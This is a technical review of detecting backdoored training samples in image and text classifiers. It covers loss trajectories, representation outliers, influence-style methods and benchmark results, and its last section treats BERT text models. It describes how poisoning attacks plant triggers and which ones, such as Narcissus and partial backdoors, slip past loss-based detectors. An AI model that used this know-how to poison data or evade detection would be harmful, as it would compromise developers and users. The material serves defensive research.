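# Detecting backdoored training data from training dynamics, influence and provenance

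## What is a backdoor in training data, and how is a detector judged?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the first backdoored neural networks, which were as accurate as the best available models on a user's own test samples but wrong on inputs the attacker chose.

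An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model, by adding altered samples to the data on which someone else will train it. This is called data poisoning, and it is a practical concern because developers get so much of their training data from people they don't know. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) describes how attackers can leave corrupted material on the web for automated collectors to pick up, or send it directly to whoever is assembling the dataset. The defender then has to find the poisoned samples among what are often tens of thousands of clean ones. Some detectors track the model's error on each sample during training, some estimate how much a sample changes the model's predictions (its influence), and some use records of where the sample came from. Others, such as ASSET (Active Separation via Offset), train a model specifically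 to separate clean and poisoned samples.

### A plane with one grey pixel

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten classes. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a poisoned photograph of a plane, labelled "bird", with one grey pixel near the bottom right that a viewer could take for a scrap of cloud. With 250 poisoned images in the training set, models in these experiments still classified 92 to 93% of clean test images correctly, the same as models trained on clean data, but assigned close to 90% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

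Because the label is false, this is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample has a label that looks correct, so a person who compares images with labels finds nothing wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that checking labels is a natural defence against dirty-label attacks but fails against clean-label ones.

Backdoors also differ in which inputs they affect. A universal backdoor works on any input with the trigger, while a partial backdoor works only on triggered inputs from a source class the attacker chooses. For example, a model with a partial backdoor might classify planes with the trigger pixel as birds but still classify cars with that pixel as cars. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured one partial backdoor that misdirected 97% of triggered images from the source class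 and only 12.1% of those from other classes. Partial attacks use cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their true label, so that the model learns that the trigger alone is not enough. The same trigger can be used for a universal or a partial backdoor.

The poison ratio is the share of the training set that is poisoned. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines it as $\epsilon = M/N$, where $M$ of the $N$ training samples are altered. Some papers instead give the poisoned share of a single class. For example, the 250 planes are 5% of the bird class but only about 0.5% of the dataset.

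### What attacker and defender can do

Most of this research assumes that the attacker contributes data but takes no part in training, while the defender holds the whole dataset, including the poisoned part, and can train any model on it. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) assumes a stronger attacker, who can control up to half the data and knows the model's architecture, the training algorithm and the possible defences. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues) assumes a weaker one, a dishonest contributor to a company that buys, cleans and resells data, who does not know all the details of training.

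In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the defender starts without knowing whether the training data is poisoned, what the poison ratio or trigger is, or which class the attacker is targeting.

Detectors differ most in the trusted data they need. Many need a base set, a small set of samples that the defender trusts to be clean. Qi and colleagues use 250 to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,000 and does not need their labels. Gao and colleagues use none, arguing that a data company often has no data it can vouch for. Detectors are therefore rarely compared under the same conditions.

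### Loss, gradient and representation

A classifier turns an image into a probability for each class. The loss is a number that measures how badly this output fits the label in the dataset. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label. If the model gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "bird", the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.3. Training is a search for the parameters $\theta$ (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the total loss small:

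$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i \mid \theta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a sample, $f(x_i \mid \theta)$ is the model's output for it, and $y_i$ is its label in the dataset, which may be incorrect.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases with the others held fixed. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of samples, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

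This procedure treats correct and false labels the same way. To lower the loss on a plane labelled "bird", the model needs some feature of the image that goes with "bird", and the grey pixel is the obvious candidate because all the poisoned planes have it. Tang and colleagues found direct evidence for this in universal backdoors. When they put the trigger on random images that belonged to none of the classes, the backdoored models assigned at least 98.7% of them to the attacker's class. The models had learned to link the trigger to that label more or less regardless of the rest of the image. Every detector of poisoned samples relies on the assumption that such a link leaves some trace.

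A detector can look for the trace inside the network. Just before the last layer produces probabilities, the network reduces the image to a list of numbers, called the image's learned representation. Images that the network treats alike have similar representations.

### Samples, models and inputs

Detecting poisoned training samples is one of several kinds of backdoor defence. Model inspection tries to determine whether a trained model has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse*, for instance, tries to reconstruct an input pattern that would cause misclassification. Run-time filtering checks each input to a deployed model. Neither requires the training data, so both suit a user who has downloaded somebody else's model.

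A defender who holds the training data benefits from working on the samples. Qi and colleagues note that a cleaned dataset can be used for any later model, so a defender can clean it with a small network and then train a large one of a quite different design. The data company that Gao and colleagues describe can hardly inspect models, since its customers train their own. Even so, Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences work on the model after training, when the attack has already succeeded.

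### Four numbers

Two of the usual measures describe the detector itself. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples that it flags; Gao and colleagues call this detection accuracy. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags. In symbols, for a flagged set $S$, a poisoned set $P$ and a clean set $C$:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \frac{|S \cap P|}{|P|}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \frac{|S \cap C|}{|C|}$$

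The other two measures describe a model trained on the data the detector left in. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A model without a backdoor can still have an ASR above zero, because ordinary mistakes count too. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a model trained on clean data put 8.0% of the triggered images into the attacker's class.

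Suppose 500 of 50,000 training samples are poisoned, and a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%. It finds 475 poisoned samples and misses 25. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 49,500 clean samples, so only about half of the samples it flags are poisoned.

Now suppose that only 25 samples are poisoned. At an FPR of 1%, the detector still flags about 500 clean samples. It can find at most 25 poisoned ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged samples is poisoned. If the dataset is clean, the detector still flags 500 samples, all of them false alarms. Gao and colleagues stress this case because they expect most real datasets to be clean.

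How much this hurts depends on what happens next. A model trained on 49,500 images instead of 50,000 will hardly suffer. Somebody who has to decide from the flagged samples whether an attack took place is in a worse position. And a really high FPR does damage the model: in Pan and colleagues' tests, a detector that wrongly flagged 40.1% of clean samples brought clean accuracy down from 93.4% to 76.9%. (Plain accuracy, the share of all samples that a detector sorts correctly, is useless at these ratios. With 25 poisoned samples in 50,000, a detector that flags nothing scores 99.95%.)

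Twenty-five poisoned samples, the number missed in the 500-sample case, can be enough for an attack to succeed. Pan and colleagues tested Narcissus, a clean-label attack, with 25 poisoned images in total, a poison ratio of 0.05%, and it reached an ASR of 99.7% without a defence.

Other attacks need far more poisoned examples to work. In one of Tran and colleagues' runs, the clean-up had a TPR of 77%, leaving 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the retrained model had an ASR of only 2.0%, against 1.2% for a model trained without poison. By contrast, Pan and colleagues report that a detector caught 98.1% of 2,500 poisoned images, but the model trained on the remaining data still had an ASR of 31.3%. Because a TPR alone can't show whether a defence worked, evaluators also have to retrain the model and measure its ASR.

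The published figures also come from a narrow range of tests. According to Abad and colleagues, over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The tests rarely included clean-label attacks and almost never included an attacker who knew the defence.

### Outliers in a finished model

The older detectors train a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way and then search its learned representations for outliers. Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, does this class by class. For all samples with a given label it subtracts the mean representation $\hat{R}$ from each representation $R(x_i)$ and finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most. Each sample then gets an outlier score,

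$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

and the defender discards the highest scorers and retrains. The number to discard is 1.5 times an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, and the defender has to supply that bound. This is an awkward requirement. With a bound of 250, the algorithm as written removes 375 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 3,750 images for the sake of at most 250.

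Tran and colleagues also proved when the method must work. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and neither the clean nor the poisoned representations have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, it is enough that the two means $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ satisfy

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires a larger gap between the means as poison gets rarer. The gap must be about 11$\sigma$ when poison makes up 5% of a class, and about 35$\sigma$ at 0.5%, which is 25 images in a class of 5,000. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed with a smaller gap.

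*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho et al., 2018) presents Activation Clustering, a method that needs no trusted data. It compresses the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. Because the split happens whether or not there is poison, a further test has to decide if either cluster is suspect. The most reliable test was to retrain without a cluster and see how the new model classifies the missing samples. It mostly gives clean samples their existing label and poisoned samples the class they originally came from. Chen and colleagues detected nearly 100% of the poisoned samples in handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but these made up a large share of the affected class, between 10 and 33%.

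Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering did much worse in later tests. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues measured an average TPR of 51.9% for Spectral Signatures and 48.9% for Activation Clustering, which had an average FPR of 32%. Neither method found any of the Narcissus samples. When the researchers cut the dirty-label attack BadNets to 25 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures missed all 25 and Activation Clustering missed 22.

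Work on representations has continued. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code. Yang and colleagues first subtract the part of each representation that a mixture of trusted images can account for, and report an average TPR above 99.5% with an FPR below 2% on each of three image datasets. These results are strong, but most are for poison ratios of 1% or 5%. With 500 poisoned samples in 50,000, an FPR of 2% would still mean discarding 990 clean ones.

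Qi and colleagues object that this procedure lets the attack take effect and then relies on the finished model happening to separate clean samples from poisoned ones, even though that separation can be faint at low poison ratios and an attacker can deliberately weaken it. A defender who controls training can also record how the model changes during training, starting with how quickly it fits each sample.

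## Are poisoned samples learned faster than clean ones?

Poisoned samples are often learned much faster than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a network on each version, and plotted the average loss separately for poisoned and clean samples. With all nine attacks, the poisoned loss fell much faster in the first few epochs. With six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs, while the clean loss was still falling steadily. The three slower attacks were SIG, which is a clean-label attack, and FC and LBA, which target the network's learned representations. With the BadNets attack, the poisoned loss also fell faster as the poison ratio rose from 1% to 5% to 10%.

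Their explanation is that a trigger is an easy shortcut to the label, whereas any ordinary class contains some hard images that a network needs many epochs to fit. Li and colleagues also argue that an attacker can't avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn either weakens the attack or requires much more poison. In their plots, the more successful attacks also showed the faster fall. If this held in general, the strongest attacks would be the easiest to detect.

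Li and colleagues cite an earlier study that found networks more accurate on clean samples than on poisoned ones early in training. They set it aside because it covered only simple BadNets attacks. That reason is odd, because BadNets is one of the six attacks whose loss dropped almost to zero within two epochs in their own experiment.

### From low loss to a clean model

Li and colleagues found that training for about five epochs and then discarding the samples with the lowest loss doesn't work as a defence. Poisoned samples have a lower loss only on average, so some still have a high loss at that point and stay in the training set, and several strong attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because after about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too.

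Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), therefore starts by changing the training loss so that the gap stays open:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{early}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is a sample's ordinary loss, the average is over the whole dataset, and $\gamma$ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. (With cross-entropy, a loss of 0.5 means the model gives the sample's label a probability of about 61%.) While $\ell$ is above the threshold, the sign is positive and training lowers the loss as usual. Once $\ell$ drops below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean samples hover around the threshold, while poisoned samples get past it because, according to Li and colleagues, their loss falls so much faster. The formula treats both kinds of sample alike, so this explanation is more an observation than a derivation.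 An existing technique called flooding, which keeps the training loss from reaching zero to prevent overfitting, separated the samples about as well against most of the attacks they tried.

After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, or 500 images in CIFAR-10. By now the model has learned the backdoor. Another 60 epochs of ordinary training on the full dataset bring its accuracy back up, and in the last 20 epochs the method switches to a second loss:

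$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{late}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}}[\ell\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{isolated}}[\ell\,]$$

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the isolated samples while lowering it on everything else, so the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the label.

It is surprising that unlearning the isolated images works, because at least 4,500 of the 5,000 poisoned images are outside the isolated set. Li and colleagues argue that because the trigger leads to a single class, a few hundred examples are enough to break the link between trigger and class for all of them. The unlearning is essential, because when they instead discarded the 500 isolated images and retrained from scratch on the rest, the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

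The isolation was very precise with a loss threshold, at least against BadNets at a poison ratio of 10%. Precision is the share of isolated samples that are poisoned, so picking samples at random would give 10%. Without the threshold, precision was 26% on CIFAR-10, 89% on a set of traffic signs and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. With the threshold at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, it was 100% on all three. However, the 500 isolated images are only a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones, so ABL's TPR as a detector is 10% in this test. ABL relies on the unlearning step to deal with the rest.

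Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7% with no loss of clean accuracy. The ASR was still 16.2% for Blend, 18.5% for Dynamic, whose trigger differs from image to image, and 29.8% for CBA. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate because its trigger mixes with the background, where clean images can contain similar patterns. At a poison ratio of 1%, the lowest at which they report results for ABL, the ASR was 13.4% or less for each of six attacks. At 70%, ABL failed against Blend and Dynamic.

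### Why a trigger is quick to learn

A more mechanical account comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*. Each step of gradient descent combines the gradients of all the samples in a batch. Clean samples differ a lot, so their gradients point in different directions and partly cancel. Poisoned samples share a trigger and a label, so their gradients point roughly the same way and add up:

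$$\sum_{x \in \text{poisoned}} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x) \approx N \cdot g_{\text{trigger}}$$

where $N$ is the number of poisoned samples in the batch and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the gradient they have in common. This fits the finding that the loss falls faster at higher poison ratios. It also suggests when the effect should fade, namely when $N$ is very small or when samples with the same trigger pull in different directions.

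The model matters as well as the data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how much weight training has to put on the poisoned samples before a model picks up the backdoor. They solved

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w\; L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w)$$

for values of $\beta$ from 0, where the poisoned set $P$ has no effect, to 1, where it counts in full alongside the clean set $D$. The last term is regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that keeps the model simple, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The backdoor learning curve is the model's loss on triggered *test* inputs, plotted against $\beta$. Its slope at the start, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, gives a single number for how readily the model learns the backdoor:

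$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

A value near 1 means that even a little weight on the poisoned data sharply reduces the loss on triggered inputs, while 0 means the loss doesn't change.

This study uses "faster" to mean at a lower weight, not after fewer epochs, so it doesn't directly test the claim about early losses. Much the same factors matter, though. More poison made the curve steeper, as did a larger or more visible trigger. The new factor is model complexity. Weakly regularised models learned the backdoor at a low weight, while strongly regularised ones learned it slowly. In some settings, Cinà and colleagues found models that classified clean inputs accurately while the backdoor mostly failed. They conclude that strong regularisation leaves a model too inflexible to learn the backdoor in addition to its main task.

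Most of this evidence comes from simple classifiers on two-class problems with 1,500 training samples. Results for deep networks suggest the same pattern, but less clearly. At a poison ratio of 5%, ResNet18 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 42% after 10 epochs and 53% after 50, while the larger ResNet50 had 72% and 81%. The slope $\theta$, estimated close to $\beta = 0$, was above 0.99 for all of these networks, so it barely distinguishes between them. If the pattern does carry over to deep networks, the early drop in loss depends partly on the defender's choices, and a defender who screens data with a heavily regularised model may see a smaller drop.

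Attacks also differ from one another in ways that an average loss can hide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked the mutual information between the input image $X$ and the network's learned representation $T$,

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t) \log \frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)},$$

which measures how much the representation still reveals about the image. They estimated it separately for poisoned and clean samples at several points in training, and also drew two-dimensional maps of the representations.

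With BadNets, the poisoned images formed their own cluster very early. This cluster later broke up into smaller ones because the network also encoded what the images originally showed. Blend also produced an early, compact cluster, but its mutual information fell almost to zero as the network kept the trigger and discarded nearly everything else. With WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, the poisoned images stayed mixed with the clean ones early on and separated only later. The samples of a clean-label attack were scattered among the clean clusters at first and then merged into the target class.

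Liu and colleagues criticise the work on ABL for looking mainly at early training and not considering different types of attack. The criticism about attack types is a bit unfair, since Li and colleagues plotted nine attacks separately. The criticism about early training is stronger, because if poisoned and clean samples separate late, an early filter has little to distinguish them by. Still, this evidence about speed is indirect because it comes from representations rather than losses, and Li and colleagues saw the loss of a similar clean-label attack drop to almost zero within two epochs.

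The study also casts doubt on the idea that all attacks leave the same trace. It scores each attack by how far the mutual information of the target class differs from that of the clean classes. BadNets, which has a visible trigger and a loss that falls almost at once, was generally one of the least conspicuous attacks by this measure. With the poison ratio of the dirty-label attacks cut to 1% and the clean-label poison also reduced, the target class as a whole ended training with nearly the same mutual information between image and representation as the clean classes, whatever the attack.

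### Where the rule breaks

Gao and colleagues found two counterexamples in a pilot study for Telltale, their detector based on the whole loss trajectory. They first used a white square on CIFAR-10 images as the trigger. With a universal backdoor, the poisoned loss was always below the clean loss, as Li and colleagues had reported. With a partial backdoor, the two losses overlapped, and the poisoned loss was often higher.

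This makes sense because the trigger combined with the source class is much less of a shortcut than the trigger alone. Poisoned samples and cover samples share a trigger, but their gradients move the model in different directions.

The other counterexample is Narcissus, the clean-label attack, with 0.05% of the dataset (25 images) poisoned. The poisoned loss was always above the clean loss, so a defender who removed the samples with the lowest loss would tend to keep the poisoned ones. The small number of poisoned images may explain why the model is slow to fit them, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model fits them worse than the average clean image.

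Li and colleagues argued that an attack whose trigger is slow to learn must either succeed less often or need much more poison. Narcissus is stronger evidence against this than the partial backdoor, because it almost always succeeded in Pan and colleagues' tests with just as little poison, despite being slow to learn.

These were pilot experiments on a single dataset, with one trigger for each case, and they say nothing about how common such attacks are in practice. But ABL has also run into trouble elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, a version of the image set with 100 classes, Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced the ASR to below 2% for BadNets, Blend and WaNet but left it at 97.6% for SIG and 95.2% for DUBA. DUBA is a dirty-label attack, so the failures are not limited to clean-label poison. (These figures don't show whether the isolation or the unlearning was at fault.)

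The assumption that poisoned samples are learned faster is a good guide for most universal, dirty-label backdoors at poison ratios of 1% and above, the cases researchers test most, but not for partial backdoors or very rare clean-label poison. Since a defender doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, low early loss is a useful clue but is unsafe to use as the only test.

### Better ways to split the data

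ABL splits the data only once, so the model also unlearns any clean images that land in the isolated set. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one behind Telltale) attribute ABL's low accuracy under some attacks to this, such as 84.1% against WaNet on CIFAR-10. Their method, ASD, starts with ten trusted images per class and updates the split at every epoch. The model learns from labels only in the clean pool and uses all other images without their labels. Because the false labels then play no part in training, poisoned samples have a *high* loss, and ASD moves the samples with the lowest loss into the clean pool. Hard clean images also have a high loss. To find them, ASD trains a copy of the model for one epoch on the whole dataset with its labels and measures how far each loss drops. Poisoned samples are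 again learned faster, but here speed is measured by the drop in loss from a given starting point, not by the loss itself. Their losses fall to about zero, while those of hard clean images fall much less, so the samples with the smallest drop join the clean pool. Over six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD had an average ASR of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 93.3%, against 2.1% and 88.7% for ABL, but training took about three times as long. The trusted images need to be clean, or nearly so. With four poisoned images among them, the ASR for Blend was 99.9%.

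ASD protects a model well but is almost useless for finding the poison, because it treats about half the dataset as suspect. Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, measured an FPR of 47.7% for it. Their own method, PIPD, uses the loss only to choose two starting groups. It trains with ABL's threshold, then takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned and the 20% with the highest as probably clean. Next it finds the internal features of the network on which the two groups differ most, scores each sample by its values on those features, and divides the dataset in two by clustering. The samples on the clean side join the clean group, which gives a better estimate of normal values, and the procedure repeats. After one round at a poison ratio of 20%, the FPR was around 30%, and a model trained on the result still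 had an ASR of 99.8% for BadNets. After three rounds, the ASR was below 2% for all four attacks tested. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the finished method had a TPR of 99.95% and an FPR of 0.06%, compared with 90.6% and 1.07% for ABL. (ABL must have isolated more than its usual 1% here, since most of these tests used a 5% poison ratio, at which 1% of the data would hold at most a fifth of the poison.) The starting groups can be quite rough, as the TPR stayed above 99.7% even when 80% of the "probably poisoned" samples were really clean. However, PIPD assumes that the dataset contains poison, and high-loss samples are a doubtful choice for the clean group under an attack like Narcissus, which is not among the nine in the study.

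Zhu and colleagues do without the split. They attach a small decoy branch to the network, running straight from the input to the classifier alongside the main layers, and train the two together. In the first epochs the decoy learns the backdoor more readily than the main branch does. This seems to contradict Cinà and colleagues' finding that simple models learn backdoors more slowly, but they compared models trained separately, whereas here two branches compete to fit the same labels. The main branch would soon learn the backdoor too, so the method adds loss terms that push the two branches towards different representations and different predictions, and it removes the decoy after training. The average ASR over five attacks on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% without the extra terms and 0.48% with them. On clean CIFAR-10 data the defended model had an accuracy of 90.4%, against 91.2% without a defence,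 about 86% for both ASD and PIPD, and 70.4% for ABL. Li and colleagues had measured a drop of less than one percentage point for ABL on clean data, so it is uncertain how much accuracy ABL loses. The decoy method produces a model without the backdoor but no list of poisoned samples, so a company that sells data to other developers would not know which samples to remove.

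## What does a sample's loss over the whole of training reveal?

A sample's loss over the whole of training shows how the model came to fit it, which the final loss does not. One image may reach a loss of 0.01 in two epochs and another in forty, but at the end of training the two look the same. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that, after training, some clean samples have about the same loss as poisoned ones, so no fixed threshold on the loss can separate the two groups precisely.

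A single early loss value can also mislead, because the gap between poisoned and clean loss can change sign during training. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) plotted average losses on CIFAR-10 under seven attacks. The model learned some kinds of poisoned image faster than clean ones and others more slowly. With Narcissus, the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss until epoch 10 and lower afterwards, so a defender would draw opposite conclusions from the losses at epochs 5 and 20.

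In the pilot study by Gao and colleagues, the Narcissus loss stayed higher throughout at the same poison ratio. They trained a smaller network than Alex and colleagues did, with batches of 4 images rather than 128, so the direction of the gap probably depends on the training set-up as well as the attack. It also depends on the amount of poison. Alex and colleagues report that one attack, which blends random noise into images, was harder to learn than clean data at a low poison ratio and easier at a high one. A detector that looks for any unusual loss trajectory doesn't have to guess the direction, but it needs an estimate of the usual trajectory.

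### Distance from known clean samples

BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics), the method that Alex and colleagues first released in 2024, gets that idea from a base set. The defender mixes 250 trusted images into the training data, trains a model for 30% of the normal number of epochs, and records the loss of every sample after each epoch. Each sample $i$ then has a trajectory

$$s_i = (\ell_{i,1},\, \ell_{i,2},\, \dots,\, \ell_{i,t}),$$

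which BaDLoss treats as a point in $t$-dimensional space. The anomaly score depends on the distances from this point to the 50 nearest trusted trajectories:

$$a_i = \sum_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{NN}_{50}(s_i)} \ln\big(\|s_i - g\|_2 + \epsilon\big)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when two trajectories coincide. Because only the nearest 50 count, a difficult clean image can still get a low score if enough of the trusted images were difficult in a similar way. The defender removes the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

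Alex and colleagues designed BaDLoss for datasets with several backdoors at once, which could happen if unrelated attackers target the same web images. Seven simultaneous attacks on CIFAR-10, together about 8% of the data, had an average ASR of 81.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Several older defences have trouble in this setting. With ABL, for instance, the attack that the model learns fastest can fill the isolated set.

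BaDLoss cut the average ASR to 8.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. The average ASR fell from 89.2% to 10.3% on GTSRB, a 43-class set of traffic signs, and from 72.8% to 19.2% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet with 1.2 million images and a total poison ratio of only 0.28%, the average ASR fell from 88.6% to 15.6%.

Some attacks survived the defence despite these averages. Sinusoid, a clean-label attack, still had an ASR of 33.5% on CIFAR-10, 46.0% on ImageNet and 53.2% on Imagenette, where it had reached only 56.5% without a defence. The CIFAR-10 average is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives it as 7.98% in one table and 11.35% in another for what appear to be the same settings. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random-noise attack, which has an ASR of 6.2% in the first table and 29.7% in the second. That attack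 reached 77.5% on a different network, ResNet-34, so its results seem to vary a lot.

The main weakness is the 40% rejection rate, which means discarding 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images to remove about 4,000 poisoned ones, an FPR of 35% or more. Lower rates didn't work. When Alex and colleagues rejected 10% of the data, the average ASR was 82.2%, no better than without a defence, though a score that ranked the poisoned samples first would have caught all of them within that 10%. Rejecting 20% lowered the average ASR to 60.2%, and rejecting 30% lowered it to 33.3%.

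This also makes it harder to compare BaDLoss with other methods. Alex and colleagues let Spectral Signatures remove 15% of the data, which brought the average ASR on CIFAR-10 down to 46.4%, lower than BaDLoss achieved when it rejected 20%. So at least some of BaDLoss's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from discarding more data. On the traffic signs, its advantage looks real, since it reached an ASR of 48.2% by rejecting 10% of the data, compared with 80.8% for Spectral Signatures at 15%.

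BaDLoss also discards more clean samples from small classes. On the traffic signs, where its true positive rate was 95.1%, it rejected 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes (about 1,300 images each) and 52.5% in the smallest (about 140 each). Alex and colleagues suspect that losses in small classes are more erratic, and suggest choosing a minimum number of trusted images from every class, but they did not test this. The 250 trusted images average fewer than six for each of the 43 classes.

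BaDLoss gave mixed results when tested against one attack at a time. Its average ASR was 4.0% on CIFAR-10 but 32.7% on the traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse reached 9.7%. Noisy trajectories are another problem. When several attacks are present, the average loss sometimes jumps, so BaDLoss ignores any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the average of the previous three epochs. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) also warned in the preprint that the method would probably work much less well in self-supervised contrastive learning, where a model learns from images without labels, because clean and poisoned samples behave much more alike in that setting.

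### A few near-certain suspects and their neighbours

Trajectories can be useful even if they reliably identify only some of the poison. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses them only to pick a small number of suspects, called seeds, and then finds the rest by their similarity to the seeds. The method, named after "seed" and "propagation", needs no trusted data. The researchers tested it on text classifiers, mostly BERT, a small language model. They fine-tuned it for three epochs, so each trajectory has only three values.

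For each sample $x_i$ with label $y_i$, SEEP takes the probability that the model gives to the label after each epoch and averages an inverse of it over the $E$ epochs:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \frac{1}{1 - p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta_e)}$$

A probability of 0.99 contributes 100 to the sum and a probability of 0.999 contributes 1,000, though the two would barely differ in an ordinary average of probabilities. When $p$ is close to 1, $1-p$ is close to the cross-entropy loss, so $\mu_i$ is roughly the average of one over the loss. The formula spreads out the scores of the samples that are easiest for the model, where He and colleagues expect most of the poison to be.

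The choice of average makes a big difference under LWS, a synonym-based text attack. Seeds chosen by the ordinary average included a few clean samples, and the search then spread from them to other clean samples. The final FPR was 46.3% on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and 87.9% on QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers. With the inverse average, it was 5.7% on SST-2 and 0.5% on QNLI.

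The seeds are the 1% of samples with the highest $\mu_i$. SEEP adds each seed's five nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer's representations to the suspects, then repeats this with the enlarged group. It fits a smooth density to the seeds at the start and stops searching once the average density at the newly added samples falls below $10^{-8}$. In the published algorithm, the batch that fails this test still counts as poisoned. The type of density matters for difficult attacks. The ASR for LWS on SST-2 rose from 29.4% to 51.0% when a Gaussian mixture replaced the kernel estimate that He and colleagues chose.

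He and colleagues also tested the method without the neighbour search, removing the same number of samples purely in order of $\mu_i$. Against InsertSent, an attack whose trigger is a fixed sentence, this worked nearly as well as the full method, with an ASR of 4.1% on SST-2 compared with 2.3%. Against LWS, it left the ASR at 95.6% on SST-2 and 48.8% on QNLI, compared with 29.4% and 15.6% for the full method. They suggest that the model may need longer to link a pattern of synonyms to a label, so many of the poisoned sentences never stand out as especially easy. The neighbour search finds these sentences because they tend to end up close together in the learned representation.

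In the main tests, with four attacks on each of four datasets, SEEP missed an average of 0.3% to 2.4% of the poisoned samples, depending on the dataset. The average FPR ranged from 0.4% on QNLI to 13.4% on AG News, a set of news articles. On AG News, the FPR for the InsertSent attack was 23%. The average ASR after retraining was between 7.7% and 12.3% on three datasets and 50.4% on OLID, a set of social media posts that may be offensive. The OLID figure overstates the backdoor's remaining effect, because a model trained on clean data already misclassifies about 43% of the triggered posts into the attacker's class.

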